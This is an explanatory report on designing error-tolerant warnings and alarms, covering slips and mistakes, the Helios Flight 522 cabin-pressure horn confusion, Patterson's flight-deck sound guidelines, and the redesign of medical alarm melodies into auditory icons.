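# Designing warnings and alarms that tolerate human error

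## What must a warning do, and what does it mean for one to tolerate error?

A warning is a signal meant to alert a person to something that needs attention. Examples include the sound of a smoke detector, the fire bell on a flight deck, the beep of a hospital ventilator and a line of red text on a control-room screen. Engineers install warnings where a machine can sense a danger but a person has to deal with it. People are known to mishear warnings, mistake one for another, forget what they mean, or silence them and carry on. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, treat these errors as ones a designer can anticipate.

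In this report, an alarm is a warning given by an attention-getting sound, light or vibration, and an alert is a warning given as a message that someone has to read and judge. The operator is the person who runs the system and must respond, such as a pilot, nurse or plant technician. Aviation regulators instead use "alert" as the general term and "warning" only for the most urgent class of alert, for conditions that a crew must notice and act on immediately.

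### From the sensor to the action

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, wrote *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) to advise the companies that design their warnings. An alert should attract the crew's attention, inform them of the condition and, in modern systems, advise them what to do. Whether it succeeds depends on the sensor, the condition that triggers the alert and the urgency that the designers assigned to that condition, as well as on the sound or light itself.

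Researchers on workplace and product warnings have concentrated on the person who receives the warning. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) describes a warning as a message that travels from a source, through a medium, to a receiver. In the version of the model that Wogalter (2002) reproduces, the receiver must notice and attend to the message, understand it, and have beliefs and motivation that favour acting on it before their behaviour changes. A blockage at one stage can keep the message from reaching the next.

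Together, the engineering and the psychology make a chain of seven links. An invented example, a boiler room in a hotel basement, illustrates it. The boiler draws its water from a feed tank. One alarm sounds when the water in the boiler falls too low, and the right response is to shut off the burner before the metal overheats. Another sounds when the feed tank is about to overflow, and the right response is to close the valve that fills it. Both alarms are beeping boxes on the same wall. One night the water in the boiler runs low.

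| Link | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor detects the condition | A float drops and closes a switch | Limescale jams the float, and no alarm sounds |
| Operator notices the signal | The caretaker hears beeping | He is wearing ear defenders beside a pump |
| Operator identifies it | He recognises the low-water alarm | He takes it for the tank alarm |
| Operator understands it | He knows that the boiler may overheat | He thinks it is a reminder to top up the water by morning |
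| Operator chooses an action | He decides to shut off the burner | He decides to run cold water into the hot boiler |
| Operator carries it out | He presses the burner's stop button | He presses the button beside it, which stops a pump |
| Operator sees whether it worked | He watches the flame go out | No lamp shows the burner's state, and he leaves with it still lit |

Only the jammed float is an equipment fault. The other six failures in the table need different remedies. A louder alarm, for example, would help only the man in ear defenders. But all six can end with the burner still running, and an investigator who knew only that might attribute them all to "operator error".

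Mistaking one alarm for another can lead a person to act promptly and make the problem worse. The caretaker who takes the low-water alarm for the tank alarm promptly closes the filling valve, as he should for a tank alarm, and so cuts off the supply to a boiler that is already short of water.

Detecting an alarm means knowing that some warning is present, while identifying it means knowing which one. A caretaker who hears every beep but can only guess between two equally frequent alarms detects all of them and identifies half. With eight such alarms, he would be right one time in eight. He lacks distinguishability, which is how reliably people can tell one warning from the others in the same set. The federal rule that opens the FAA's *Consideration for Alerting* (2013) covers both detection and identification. It requires alerts to be "readily and easily detectable and intelligible" under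 all foreseeable operating conditions, including when several alerts occur at once. The FAA gives the example of a fire warning for one engine that the crew could mistake for a fire in another. It also advises that any sound with more than one meaning should be paired with a visual or tactile signal that shows which meaning applies, a precaution whose importance became clear with the loss of Helios Flight 522 in 2005.

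A warning can also sound when nobody needs to act. A false alarm is one given when the condition it signals is absent, as when a broken float switch reports low water in a full boiler. A nuisance alarm is technically correct but needs no action, such as a low-water alarm that sounds while an engineer is draining the boiler for repairs. The FAA instead distinguishes the two by cause. It defines a false alert as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, and a nuisance alert as an inappropriate or unnecessary one from a system that is working as designed. When shower steam sets off a smoke detector, the alarm is false by the first definition because there is no fire, but a nuisance by the FAA's because nothing has broken. The difference matters when comparing published rates, because the share of warnings that are true depends on which ones were counted as false, as well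 as on how rare the danger is. According to the FAA, frequent alerts of either kind add to the crew's workload and lower their confidence in the system, and they may then ignore a real alert.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The usual way to sort human errors is by what the person intended. The psychologist James Reason sets it out in Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. If someone meant to act but the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the action went as planned and the plan itself was inadequate, it is a mistake. His examples are medical:

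- A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip, a failure in carrying out the action.
- A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse, a failure of memory or attention.
- A physician who adjusts an antibiotic for a kidney patient with the wrong formula has made a mistake. He did just what he set out to do.

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) analyzed roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection, to find out where slips come from. Many involved similar objects. For example, people put the lid of a sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size opening, or poured from the wrong one of two glass jars. He also named the mode error, in which a person does something that would be correct if the system were in a different state, such as typing text while a computer editor is treating every keystroke as a command.

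Norman's account explains why the last link belongs in the boiler-room chain. He argues that to catch a slip, a person needs feedback on what happened and has to see that it differs from what they intended. One of his informants poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and noticed the mistake only when she went to pour the coffee. Without feedback, slips go unnoticed. Such slips are presumably missing from collections like Norman's, which makes his incidents a poor guide to how often slips occur.

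Misidentifying a warning is hard to classify in this scheme. The caretaker who closed the filling valve did what he intended, but his plan was wrong, which sounds like a mistake. Yet Reason lists the misidentification of signals among slips and lapses, as a failure of recognition, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace regulator, gives reading the wrong gauge as a standard example of a slip. HSE admits that some errors are hard to place in a single category. The category matters because it affects the remedy. HSE says that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, but that training based on good procedures is the key to avoiding mistakes.

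### Tolerance, prevention and training

A design is error-tolerant if it catches or undoes a foreseeable human error before the error causes harm. Prevention instead aims to make the error less likely. Norman (1983), in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, distinguished these aims when he looked for principles that would reduce both the occurrence of errors and their effects.

In the boiler room, training would mean drilling the caretaker until he knows both sounds. Replacing one of the beeping boxes with a bell or putting a cover over the pump's stop button would be prevention. Tolerance applies after he has made a mistake. A separate switch could cut the burner if the water keeps falling, whatever he does with the valve, or a lamp could show him that the flame is still lit while he has time to go back.

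The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) has a similar division in its criteria for managing crew error. Equipment should discourage errors through means such as switch guards, interlocks and confirmation steps, which is mostly prevention. The other criteria concern tolerance. The crew should be able to detect an error or recover from it. The effects of an error should be evident to the crew and leave continued safe flight and landing possible. System logic or redundancy should keep an error from having any effects.

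A warning's wording can have this property. The FAA advises designers to word spoken messages so that a listener who misses a word will not misinterpret the rest, and therefore to avoid beginning with "don't". For example, a pilot who misses the first word of "don't descend" hears an order to descend.

Warnings also help crews discover their own errors, though some do this better than others. The take-off configuration warning indicates that the pilots have set the aircraft up wrongly for take-off. If a pilot accidentally shuts down a hydraulic pump, however, the alert describes the state of the hydraulics, and the FAA points out that this may not be enough for the crew to distinguish their own error from a system fault. When error is only one of several possible causes, the FAA regards the alert as insufficient unless other information lets the crew find and correct the error.

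### Should the design expect the error?

The claim to be tested is that designers should plan for foreseeable errors. Donald Norman argued for it using the loss of Phobos 1, a probe on its way to Mars. In 1988 a Soviet ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands to the probe. The garbled code set off a test sequence intended only for checks on the ground, and the probe tumbled and was lost. Norman wrote that if radio interference had corrupted the same command, everyone would have blamed the designers for leaving out the standard error-detecting codes. He considered human error at least as predictable as electrical noise and saw no reason to treat it differently.

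Human error is predictable in the sense that engineers can foresee the kind of error and the circumstances that make it more likely. That is enough to justify a guard or a backup, but not to calculate how much risk either one removes. The FAA holds that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors, and HSE warns against quoting precise probabilities of human failure without stating the assumptions behind them. The analogy with electrical noise is weaker for this reason, since engineers can measure noise.

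US law has adopted a qualified form of the claim. Since 2013, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* has required airliner equipment to help crews manage, "to the extent practicable", the errors that manufacturers can reasonably expect in service. The requirement does not cover malice, recklessness, acts under threat, or errors of skill in flying by hand.

The opposing view is that trained operators can be relied on to know their alarms, and it rests on more than manufacturers' convenience. The same section of the law requires manufacturers to design for qualified crew members trained in the use of the equipment. The FAA accepts that some of the most urgent alerts, including ground-proximity warnings, bring up no checklist, because crews know the response from training or basic airmanship. Crews would have no time to read one anyway. People also correct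 many problems that no designer anticipated. The FAA reports that crew performance and error were significant factors in a majority of airliner accidents, but a count of accidents leaves out every flight on which the crew prevented one. Some errors do come from ignorance, and instruction is the remedy when, for example, nobody has told a caretaker what the low-water alarm means.

The weak point of this view is that skill brings errors of its own. Absent-minded slips occur in practised routines, which people carry out with little attention, and Reason calls them the penalty for being skilled. His example of a misread signal is a train driver who knows what red means but sees a red light as green because he has always met a green one at that spot. Reason also cites British studies of trains that passed signals at danger, in which a relatively small number of signals accounted for a very large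 proportion of the cases. He infers that signals that were hard to see or badly placed were more of a problem than error-prone drivers. I would give this more weight if he supplied the traffic figures, since more errors will occur at a busy signal than at a quiet one even when both are equally clear. Still, it is the right sort of evidence, because it shows where errors happen as well as who makes them.

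The dispute over alarms is about why people confuse them. If the caretaker mixes up his two beeping boxes because he never learned them, a morning's instruction may be enough. But if he has learned both and still mixes them up at three in the morning with a pump running, more instruction will do little, and someone has to change the boxes or what happens when he picks the wrong one.

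## Can one sound safely carry two meanings?

On 14 August 2005, Helios Airways Flight 522, a Boeing 737-300, crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people on board. The aircraft used the same intermittent horn to warn pilots on the ground that the aircraft was set up wrongly for take-off and to warn them in the air that cabin pressure was too low. The Greek accident investigation board (AAIASB) concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006) that the crew had confused the two warnings.

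### The climb from Larnaca

A 737 maintains its cabin pressure by pumping air in and releasing a controlled amount through a valve. In automatic mode, a controller adjusts the valve throughout the flight, but in manual mode the valve stays where it is until a pilot moves it.

On the previous flight, cabin crew had reported ice and hard bangs around a rear door. To look for leaks, a ground engineer turned the pressure selector to manual and pressurised the parked aircraft. He later said he had turned the selector back, but the investigators believed it had stayed in manual, since the pilots had no reason to choose that setting and never operated the valve by hand. The maintenance manual ended the test with an instruction to return the aircraft to its initial condition and listed three items to reset, but the selector was not among them.

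The pilots had three chances to find the error: the preflight set-up, the checklist before engine start and the checklist after take-off. A green light marked MANUAL was on each time. But green does not normally indicate a fault on a flight deck, where cautions are amber and warnings red. The pre-start checklist also covered eight pressurisation settings with one answer, "set". Many pilots told the investigators informally that they had given this answer after checking only the cruise and landing altitudes.

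With the valve fixed partly open, cabin pressure fell almost as fast as the pressure outside. The table gives cabin pressure as cabin altitude, the height at which the outside air would have the same pressure. Times are UTC, three hours behind local time. The cabin figure for the captain's call is interpolated between recorded values, and the last cabin figure is an estimate by the pressure controller's manufacturer.

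| Time | Aircraft altitude (feet) | Cabin altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:07:13 | Ground level | Ground level | Take-off |
| 06:12:38 | 12,040 | About 10,000 | The horn sounds |
| 06:14:11 | 15,966 | About 13,000 | The captain calls the airline's operations centre |
| 06:14 | About 17,000 | About 13,800 | The master caution light comes on |
| 06:14 | About 18,000 | About 14,700 | Oxygen masks drop in the passenger cabin |
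| 06:20:21 | 28,900 | Not recorded | The crew's last radio transmission ends |
| 06:23:32 | 34,000 | About 24,000 | The aircraft levels off |

When the horn sounded, the pilots should have put on their oxygen masks and stopped the climb. According to the flight recorder, one of them instead briefly disconnected the autopilot, then disconnected the automatic throttle and pulled the throttles back. Both systems were on again within half a minute. Pulling back the throttles is the right response when the horn sounds on a runway, because the pilot then has to abandon the take-off.

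According to the airline's dispatcher, the captain reported "Take-off configuration warning on" and an equipment cooling fault. Fans cool the electronics on a 737, and the sensors that detect a failed fan also respond to thin air. The falling pressure had therefore lit warning lights that appeared to show an unrelated fault.

The dispatcher handed the call to the engineer who had tested the aircraft that night. Five days later, the engineer told police he had asked the captain to confirm that the pressurisation was set to automatic, and that the captain had replied by asking where the cooling system's circuit breakers were. Nobody recorded the conversation. The engineer's first statement, as AAIASB summarises it, includes the circuit breakers but not the question about pressurisation.

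The master caution had the same weakness as the horn because it signalled more than one condition. It is an amber light in front of the pilots that directs them to other panels. Either the cooling fault or the falling passenger masks could have set it off, and the investigators could not tell which came first. Because nobody cancelled the light for 53 seconds, the second event could not light it again. A separate light on the overhead panel showed that the masks had dropped, but nothing prompted the pilots to look up a second time.

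The autopilot flew the programmed route to Athens and then entered a holding pattern at 34,000 feet. At 08:32 a Greek fighter pilot reported that the captain's seat was empty and someone in the first officer's seat was slumped over the controls. A cabin attendant who held a commercial pilot's licence reached the cockpit at about 08:49. Within about a minute the left engine stopped for lack of fuel. The attendant made several distress calls, but the radio did not transmit them. The right engine stopped at 08:59:47, at 7,084 feet, and the aircraft hit a hillside less than four minutes later.

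### Why the context was not enough

Engineers had designed the take-off warning to sound only on the ground. In theory, a pilot who hears the horn in flight can therefore deduce that the cabin pressure is low. The AAIASB acknowledged that, with hindsight, confusing the two warnings looked irrational.

According to the investigators, captains routinely hear the horn on the ground, when they briefly advance the throttles to check that it works. They also hear it if they try to take off with the aircraft wrongly set up, but most are unlikely ever to hear it in flight because of a pressure problem. The investigators argued that people under stress fall back on the reaction they have practised most often, and pilots have practised responding to this horn on the ground with their hands on the throttles.

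Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pilot has heard the horn 500 times, 499 of them on the ground. Based on the sound alone, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it concerns the take-off settings. If the aircraft is already flying, however, the chance of a genuine take-off warning is zero. The designers relied on the pilot to take this into account, but a startled pilot is likely to react out of habit to the sound alone.

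Even a pilot who remembers that a genuine take-off warning cannot sound in flight can misinterpret the horn, because it could mean either that cabin pressure is low or that the take-off warning has malfunctioned. A malfunction is plausible because the aircraft uses sensors to detect whether it is on the ground, and sensors can fail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reports in *Boeing 737 Cabin Altitude Warning Confusion* (2009) that the Helios crew took the horn for a false take-off warning. Relying on context to distinguish the two warnings works only if pilots never suspect a false alarm.

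Nobody can establish exactly what the Helios pilots thought. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of sound, so it held nothing from the climb. The investigators considered whether the captain, a German speaking English under stress, had understood what the horn meant but called it by its more familiar name. They thought this unlikely, because a pilot who knew that the pressure was low would hardly have pulled back the throttles, resumed the climb and asked about cooling fans.

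Lack of oxygen, or hypoxia, then made the error harder to correct. AAIASB reproduces a medical scale on which people show almost no impairment up to 10,000 feet, apart from poorer night vision. Between 10,000 and 15,000 feet, their judgement declines. Above that, thinking slows and pilots have difficulty recognising an emergency. The Helios cabin was at about 10,000 feet when the horn sounded and reached 14,700 feet just over two minutes later. Hypoxia is therefore a good explanation for why the crew did not reconsider, but not for their first reaction. By the time the aircraft levelled off, the cabin was at an altitude where people suddenly cut off from oxygen can act rationally for only a few minutes.

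The horn probably made it harder for the pilots to think, and it was still sounding while the captain talked to the ground. The button to silence it was on the overhead panel, between the cabin altitude gauge and the pressure controls. The investigators pointed out that the pilots would have had to recognise a pressurisation problem before they knew to press it.

### The crews who came before

Other 737 crews had made the same mistake and survived. Two searches of NASA's reporting system, where American crews describe their own incidents, together covered 1994 to 2005 and found ten reports from crews who had mistaken the pressure warning for a take-off warning, at least briefly. Eight of the crews blamed expectations formed in training and everyday flying. The other two had just had a different fault involving the sensor that detects whether the aircraft is on the ground, so they thought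 of that sensor first.

AAIASB also describes individual cases from before the accident:

- In February 2001 the crew of a 737-700 in Norway decided that the horn was a false take-off warning and pulled a circuit breaker to silence it. They put on their masks only when a light showed that the passenger masks had dropped, after about two minutes at 25,000 feet.
- In September 2002 an Irish crew heard the horn at about 24,000 feet, searched for a configuration fault and moved the throttles. The captain then noticed that the air-conditioning units were off. The cabin had reached 14,000 feet.
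- In a case that NASA circulated in December 2004, a 737-300 was slowly losing pressure at 37,000 feet while its crew tried to trace a suspected sensor fault. The first officer happened to remember the horn's other meaning. The reporting pilot thought that they might otherwise have carried on until they passed out.

A visual cue corrected the misidentification in the first two cases, and a colleague's memory did in the third. None of these cues came at the same time as the horn.

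In July 2002, the investigators in Norway recommended that the airline, the Norwegian aviation authority and Boeing evaluate the use of one horn for both warnings and the lack of a warning light for low cabin pressure like the one on the MD-80 airliner. NASA addressed its bulletin to Boeing on 14 December 2004 and copied many FAA offices. Helios 522 crashed eight months later with the shared horn still in place. AAIASB listed the manufacturer's ineffective measures after earlier pressurisation incidents as one of the underlying causes. FAA's *Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522* also criticises how safety information reached airlines, especially information about the many precursors to the accident.

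The pattern is easier to see after a crash. Ten admissions over more than a decade do not show how often crews were confused, because many crews never file a report and nobody counted the times pilots understood the horn at once. Overall rates of reported pressurisation and air-conditioning problems do not show how often crews understood the horn either, because they count problems of every kind. Boeing could point out, though, that the 737 had fewer such reports per million departures than comparable types: 2.7, against 6.3 for the DC-9 and MD-80 family and 8.5 for the 727.

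Some crews did recognise the horn. In November 2004 another Irish crew heard it in cruise, put on their masks immediately and descended. In December 2004 the Helios aircraft had suddenly lost pressure near the end of a flight at 35,000 feet, and its crew began an emergency descent. Both events happened in cruise, where simulator sessions typically present a loss of pressure, whereas Flight 522 had a gradual problem during the climb. Two successes prove little, but they suggest that crews recognised the horn more readily when the emergency resembled the one they had practised.

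### Notices, memory items and lights

Before the accident, a page of Helios's operating procedures dated 5 August 2005 already required pilots to put on oxygen masks as the first step when the cabin altitude warning horn sounded. This is good advice for a crew that has identified the horn, but the Helios pilots apparently thought they were hearing a different warning, so the instruction did not seem to apply.

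The first remedies after the crash mostly gave crews more instruction. The FAA issued an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order about an aircraft type, that gave crews improved procedures for setting the pressurisation before flight and interpreting the horn. Airworthiness Directive 2006-13-13 made certain emergency procedures immediate-action items, which pilots must perform from memory.

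On 30 September 2009 EASA reported several more incidents since that directive in which 737 crews had failed to recognise or respond properly to a genuine pressure warning. One crew at first took the horn for a mobile phone. In every case the pilots understood the warning only after they looked at the cabin altitude instruments on the overhead panel. Some had learned in training to react only to a rapid loss of pressure. In some cases the equipment cooling light delayed them further, as it may have delayed the Helios crew.

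In a safety alert issued on 7 July 2008, the FAA took a better approach, which EASA endorsed. Pilots were to put on their masks immediately whenever the intermittent horn sounded in flight. Unlike the earlier instruction, this one does not require them to know what the horn means before they act. They can work that out afterwards, with their ability to think protected if the pressure is low. If the horn was a false take-off warning, they have only worn masks unnecessarily for a few minutes. The rule tolerates confusion between the two meanings, but it does not help a pilot who believes that a phone is ringing. EASA's bulletin also had no legal force.

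Regulators later required new cockpit lights to show which condition set off the horn. The FAA says the accident led to these design changes, which were meant to ensure that crews identified the cabin altitude warning and reacted correctly.

### Training or redesign?

In paragraph 5.c(8) of *Flightcrew Alerting* (Advisory Circular 25.1322-1), the FAA permits different conditions to share a sound but advises adding a second cue that identifies the condition. It does not accept the phase of flight as the only way to tell the meanings apart. The guidance is not mandatory and is aimed mainly at new aircraft.

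By that standard, the Helios cockpit lacked the right light, although it had many others. The master caution did not identify a specific condition, and the cooling lights indicated the wrong one. The light for the passenger masks was accurate, but it came on about two minutes after the horn. The cabin altitude gauge showed the pressure problem from the start, but a pilot had to already suspect the pressure and look up to see it.

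There is a reasonable case for relying on training. An airline can brief every crew within weeks without modifying any aircraft, and some crews had recognised the horn. The Helios pilots had also overlooked the selector at three checks, which a better horn would not have prevented. The first officer's training records contained many remarks about his checklist discipline.

But pilots also learn what the horn means from everyday experience. Every preflight test reinforces its meaning on the ground, and a pilot will hear many such tests between simulator sessions. Adding a slow loss of pressure during the climb to those sessions would probably help, but it could not make the event as familiar as the test. The incidents after 2006 show that instruction did not eliminate the confusion. It may have become rarer, but EASA gave no number of flights from which to calculate a rate.

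The evidence for redesign also has gaps. No trial compared crews who had the new lights with crews who did not. Pilots can also miss a light, as the Helios pilots did when the green MANUAL indication was lit for the whole flight. Unlike that indication, a warning light that comes on with the horn is newly lit when the pilots are looking for an explanation. It also identifies the condition while the cabin is still near 10,000 feet and they can probably still reason. Unless the aircraft can descend by itself, that is the best time to catch the error. A sound with two meanings should therefore have a second cue in the original design, with training to support it.

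A more thorough redesign would give each condition its own sound. This would help only if pilots could tell the sounds apart and remember what each one means, and most pilots would almost never hear the pressure warning outside a simulator. The crew that thought of a mobile phone had trouble identifying even a horn that sounds in routine tests.

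## Which alarm sounds do people confuse, and which do they tell apart?

The Lockheed L-1011 airliner signalled low cabin pressure with a train of thumps over a swishing noise, unlike the 737's horn. Patterson and a colleague taught people to name this sound and nine others recorded on airliners (Patterson, 1982, *Guide lines for auditory warning systems on civil aircraft*). While learning, the listeners mistook the thumps for a take-off horn only 4 per cent of the time, so the mistake that apparently misled the Helios crew was rare. But they named the thumps correctly only 47 per cent of the time, the lowest score in the set, and 21 per cent of the time they mistook them for the signal to evacuate the passengers.

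Britain's Civil Aviation Authority asked a Medical Research Council laboratory in Cambridge for help because pilots complained that flight decks had too many warning sounds, and that the sounds were too loud and confusing. Roy Patterson, who studied hearing at the laboratory, wrote in *Guidelines for the design of auditory warning sounds* that all three complaints were justified. Some aircraft had as many as 15 sounds, which manufacturers had added one at a time over the years without ever designing them as a set.

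### Reading a confusion matrix

Patterson recorded his listeners' answers in a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often people mistook each warning for each of the others. To see how to read one, suppose the hotel installs a gas-leak bell alongside the two beeping boxes in its boiler room. An engineer plays each alarm 100 times in random order and asks the caretaker to name it.

| Alarm played | He says "low water" | He says "tank overflow" | He says "gas leak" |
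|---|---|---|---|
| Low-water beeper | 60 | 38 | 2 |
| Tank beeper | 18 | 80 | 2 |
| Gas bell | 1 | 1 | 98 |

Each row adds up to 100, and the correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The caretaker is right 238 times out of 300, or 79 per cent, but his errors are not evenly spread. He hardly ever mistakes the bell. Nearly all his errors are between the two beepers, so one of those is the sound to change. The 38 mistakes are the most dangerous, since each would cut off the boiler's water. Each of the 18 would leave the boiler cold and the floor wet.

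The columns show how often each of his answers is right. He says "tank overflow" 119 times, although that alarm sounded only 100 times, and 80 of the 119 answers (67 per cent) are right. So some of the difference between the 38 and the 18 comes from his habit of saying "tank" when he is unsure. Patterson adjusted for such habits before testing which confusions were too frequent to be chance.

A test in a noisy room would need another column for alarms that the caretaker did not hear at all.

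### Shared rhythm

Patterson chose his ten sounds from 54 recordings to be as distinct as possible, and he evened out their loudness so that listeners could not use it as a clue. Even so, only 64 per cent of the answers were correct during the first learning session. Listeners identified the fire bell correctly 98 per cent of the time and the take-off warning, an intermittent horn, 59 per cent of the time. They mistook the horn for the autopilot-disconnect warning 13 per cent of the time and for the incoming-radio-call signal 11 per cent.

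The horn and the autopilot warning differ greatly in pitch and tone but share a rhythm. The horn has a fixed pitch, while the autopilot warning rises repeatedly, like a siren being restarted. The horn sounds for 300 milliseconds and stops for 100, and the autopilot warning sounds for 260 and stops for 140, so both repeat two and a half times a second. Elsewhere in the matrix, Patterson found that listeners confused other sounds with similar rhythms. They mixed up the altitude alert and the undercarriage warning, two continuous tones that were far apart in pitch. They also mixed up the evacuation signal and the cabin-pressure thumps, which both pulse five or six times a second.

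Listeners mistook the overspeed warning for the glide-slope warning 21 per cent of the time, even though the first clacks 17 times a second and the second clucks five times a second. Patterson thought this was partly because the two sounds have a similar spectrum, or mix of frequencies. He inferred the role of rhythm by listening to the confused pairs afterwards. A stricter test would have changed only the rhythm of one sound and measured the confusions again.

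These listeners were beginners, and pilots would do better. A week later the listeners still knew about seven of the ten warnings, and after retraining they made too few errors to analyse. Training therefore reduces this kind of confusion, at least when people are tested in a quiet room a week later, but it may not remove the confusion entirely. Patterson cites a survey in which working pilots made some errors when they heard recordings of the warnings from their own aircraft.

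### How many sounds can people name?

When Patterson played two sounds that people had confused one after the other, the difference was obvious. But an alarm in use usually sounds alone, so the operator has to identify it from memory. Psychologists call this absolute judgement, and people are surprisingly poor at it when the things differ in only one respect.

In the early 1950s the psychologist Irwin Pollack asked listeners to identify tones that differed only in pitch. They never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often confused five or more. Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitches barely helped. People who could identify five high tones, and separately five low ones, could not identify all ten in a combined set. A few people with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 notes, but designers cannot assume that the people hearing an alarm will have this ability.

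Researchers express this limit in bits. A listener who transmits *b* bits can sort sounds into about 2<sup>*b*</sup> categories without error. Listeners reached 2.5 bits for pitch, or about six categories, and 2.3 bits for loudness, or about five. When they judged pitch and loudness together, they reached 3.1 bits, or about nine categories, rather than the 4.8 bits, or 28 categories, they would have reached if the two abilities added up. Each extra dimension therefore helps, but adds less than it would on its own. When Pollack and a colleague varied six features of a sound at once, including its pitch, loudness, duration and rate of interruption, listeners reached 7.2 bits, or about 150 categories.

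A designer who needs more than five or six alarms should therefore make them differ in several ways at once. Patterson's beginners slowed down at a similar number when learning real warnings. They learned the first four to six within a few trials, but each additional warning took about five more minutes. All of them eventually learned the ten, so six is not a fixed limit on how many sounds people can remember.

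### Patterson's guidelines

Patterson turned his results and earlier research on hearing into design rules for flight decks.

| Feature | Guideline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | Main components 15 to 25 decibels above the level at which background noise hides them | Quieter sounds are easy to miss, and louder ones annoy and drown out speech |
| Spectrum | More than four harmonically related components between 500 and 5,000 hertz, with at least four of the strongest between 1,000 and 4,000 | Related components fuse into one sound, and hearing is most dependable in this range |
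| Pulse | 100 to 150 milliseconds long, with a rise and fall of 20 to 30 milliseconds each | Listeners have time to detect it, and a gradual start is unlikely to startle them |
| Rhythm | Five or more pulses in a distinctive pattern | Listeners are less likely to confuse it with another warning |
| Gaps between pulses | Under 150 milliseconds for urgent warnings, over 300 for others | Closely spaced pulses sound more urgent |
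| Number | No more than six sounds for immediate action, and up to three for everything else | Learning slows after the first six or seven |

The rule on loudness rests on masking, which happens when one sound makes another inaudible. Masking depends less on the total power of the two sounds than on where that power lies. A noise with a million times the power of a signal can leave it perfectly audible if the two occupy different frequencies. The ear behaves like a row of filters, each of which admits a narrow band of frequencies, and only noise within the band of the signal hides it. For a listener of about 40, Patterson put the width of the band at 15 per cent of its central frequency. The power that a component needs to be just detectable is then

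*P* = 0.15 × *f* × *N*,

where *f* is the frequency of the component and *N* is the power of the noise in each hertz around it.

Suppose the noise on a flight deck measures 40 decibels per hertz near 2,000 hertz. The auditory filter there is 300 hertz wide, which adds about 25 decibels, so a component at 2,000 hertz becomes detectable at about 65 decibels. Under Patterson's rule, it should be between 80 and 90 decibels. The strongest components of the intermittent horn on the BAC 1-11, an airliner of the period, were 16 and 17 decibels above the rule's upper limit. The manufacturer could have turned the horn down by 15 decibels with little risk that crews would miss it. Experiments with sirens had shown that people absorbed in a task occasionally overlook even a very loud signal, and that more volume does not help.

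Masking can also make a sound harder to recognise without hiding it completely. The Boeing 727's fire bell had a rich tone on the ground. In level flight, wind and engine noise would have hidden all but two of the tone's components, making the bell sound thinner and probably changing its pitch. A pilot who learned the sound during preflight checks would have to recognise a different one in the air.

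Laboratory work on hearing gives most of these rules good support, but the complete design is less certain. Patterson built a prototype warning for an unsafe undercarriage to show how the rules fitted together, though he had not tried it on a flight deck.

### Eight melodies with one rhythm

In 2006, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets technical standards for electrical equipment, added alarm melodies to its standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8. There was one melody for each of eight categories: general, cardiovascular, ventilation, oxygenation, temperature, drug administration, artificial perfusion (pumping blood by machine) and power failure. The standard also included guidance based on Patterson's work, but the melodies broke his rule about distinctive rhythms because every high-priority alarm consisted of three notes, a short gap and two more notes.

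The melodies were also alike in pitch and timbre. Foley, Anderson and Schutz (2020), in *Re-Sounding Alarms*, point out that the medium-priority versions all lie within one octave and start on the same note. Listeners often confuse the temperature alarm, which begins C-D-E, with the cardiovascular alarm, which begins C-E-G. All the melodies had the same timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a trumpet playing the same note. Foley and colleagues blame the standard for this, but Edworthy (2023), in *Making it easier to listen to clinical alarms*, writes that the standard fixed only the rhythm and that manufacturers could have varied the timbre and the octave but typically did not.

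The committee had practical reasons for choosing simple tones. Many devices of the time had cheap sounders like those in musical greeting cards, which could play little else. But nobody tested the melodies on listeners before the standard adopted them. Later experiments showed how hard they were:

- Only one of 22 medical professionals managed to name every alarm correctly on two consecutive trials, according to Ferreira, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms*.
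- In another experiment, which Foley and colleagues cite, two of 14 nurses identified the whole set. The nurses did worse when alarms overlapped.
- People with musical training learned the melodies more easily than people without it, which is a poor property for a hospital alarm.

Foley and colleagues also quote recognition rates of 39 per cent for nurses and 33 per cent for anaesthesiologists, but do not say whether those people heard the standard melodies. The stronger evidence is that few people could name the whole set even after being taught it. One designer of the melodies later acknowledged their shortcomings and joined the call to replace them.

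### Replacing melodies with auditory icons

Judy Edworthy, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth, led the search for replacements. She and her colleagues favoured auditory icons, alarm sounds that resemble what they signal. The ones they developed include a heartbeat for cardiovascular problems, a breath in and out for ventilation, irregular dripping for oxygenation, churning water for perfusion, a whistling kettle for temperature, a shaken pill bottle for drugs, and a motor that starts then cuts out for equipment failure.

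An experiment published in 2017 compared two versions of the icons with the old melodies and two other new sets. Each participant heard the eight sounds of one set once, then tried to name them all in each of ten rounds. Edworthy, McNeer and colleagues (2018) report in *Updating an international medical device standard* that participants named about 80 per cent of the icons correctly after one hearing and 90 to 95 per cent a couple of rounds later. People learning the melodies were still below 50 per cent after ten rounds.

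The same team measured how well people could tell where a sound came from, since a nurse needs to know which bed an alarm is for. Participants sat in a ring of eight loudspeakers. They misplaced one in four of the melodies and one in ten of the icons, probably because richer sounds give listeners more cues to direction. In a later test, participants had to locate icons while doing arithmetic in recorded intensive-care noise. Their accuracy fell from 90 to 75 per cent, about the same as for melodies heard in silence with no other task.

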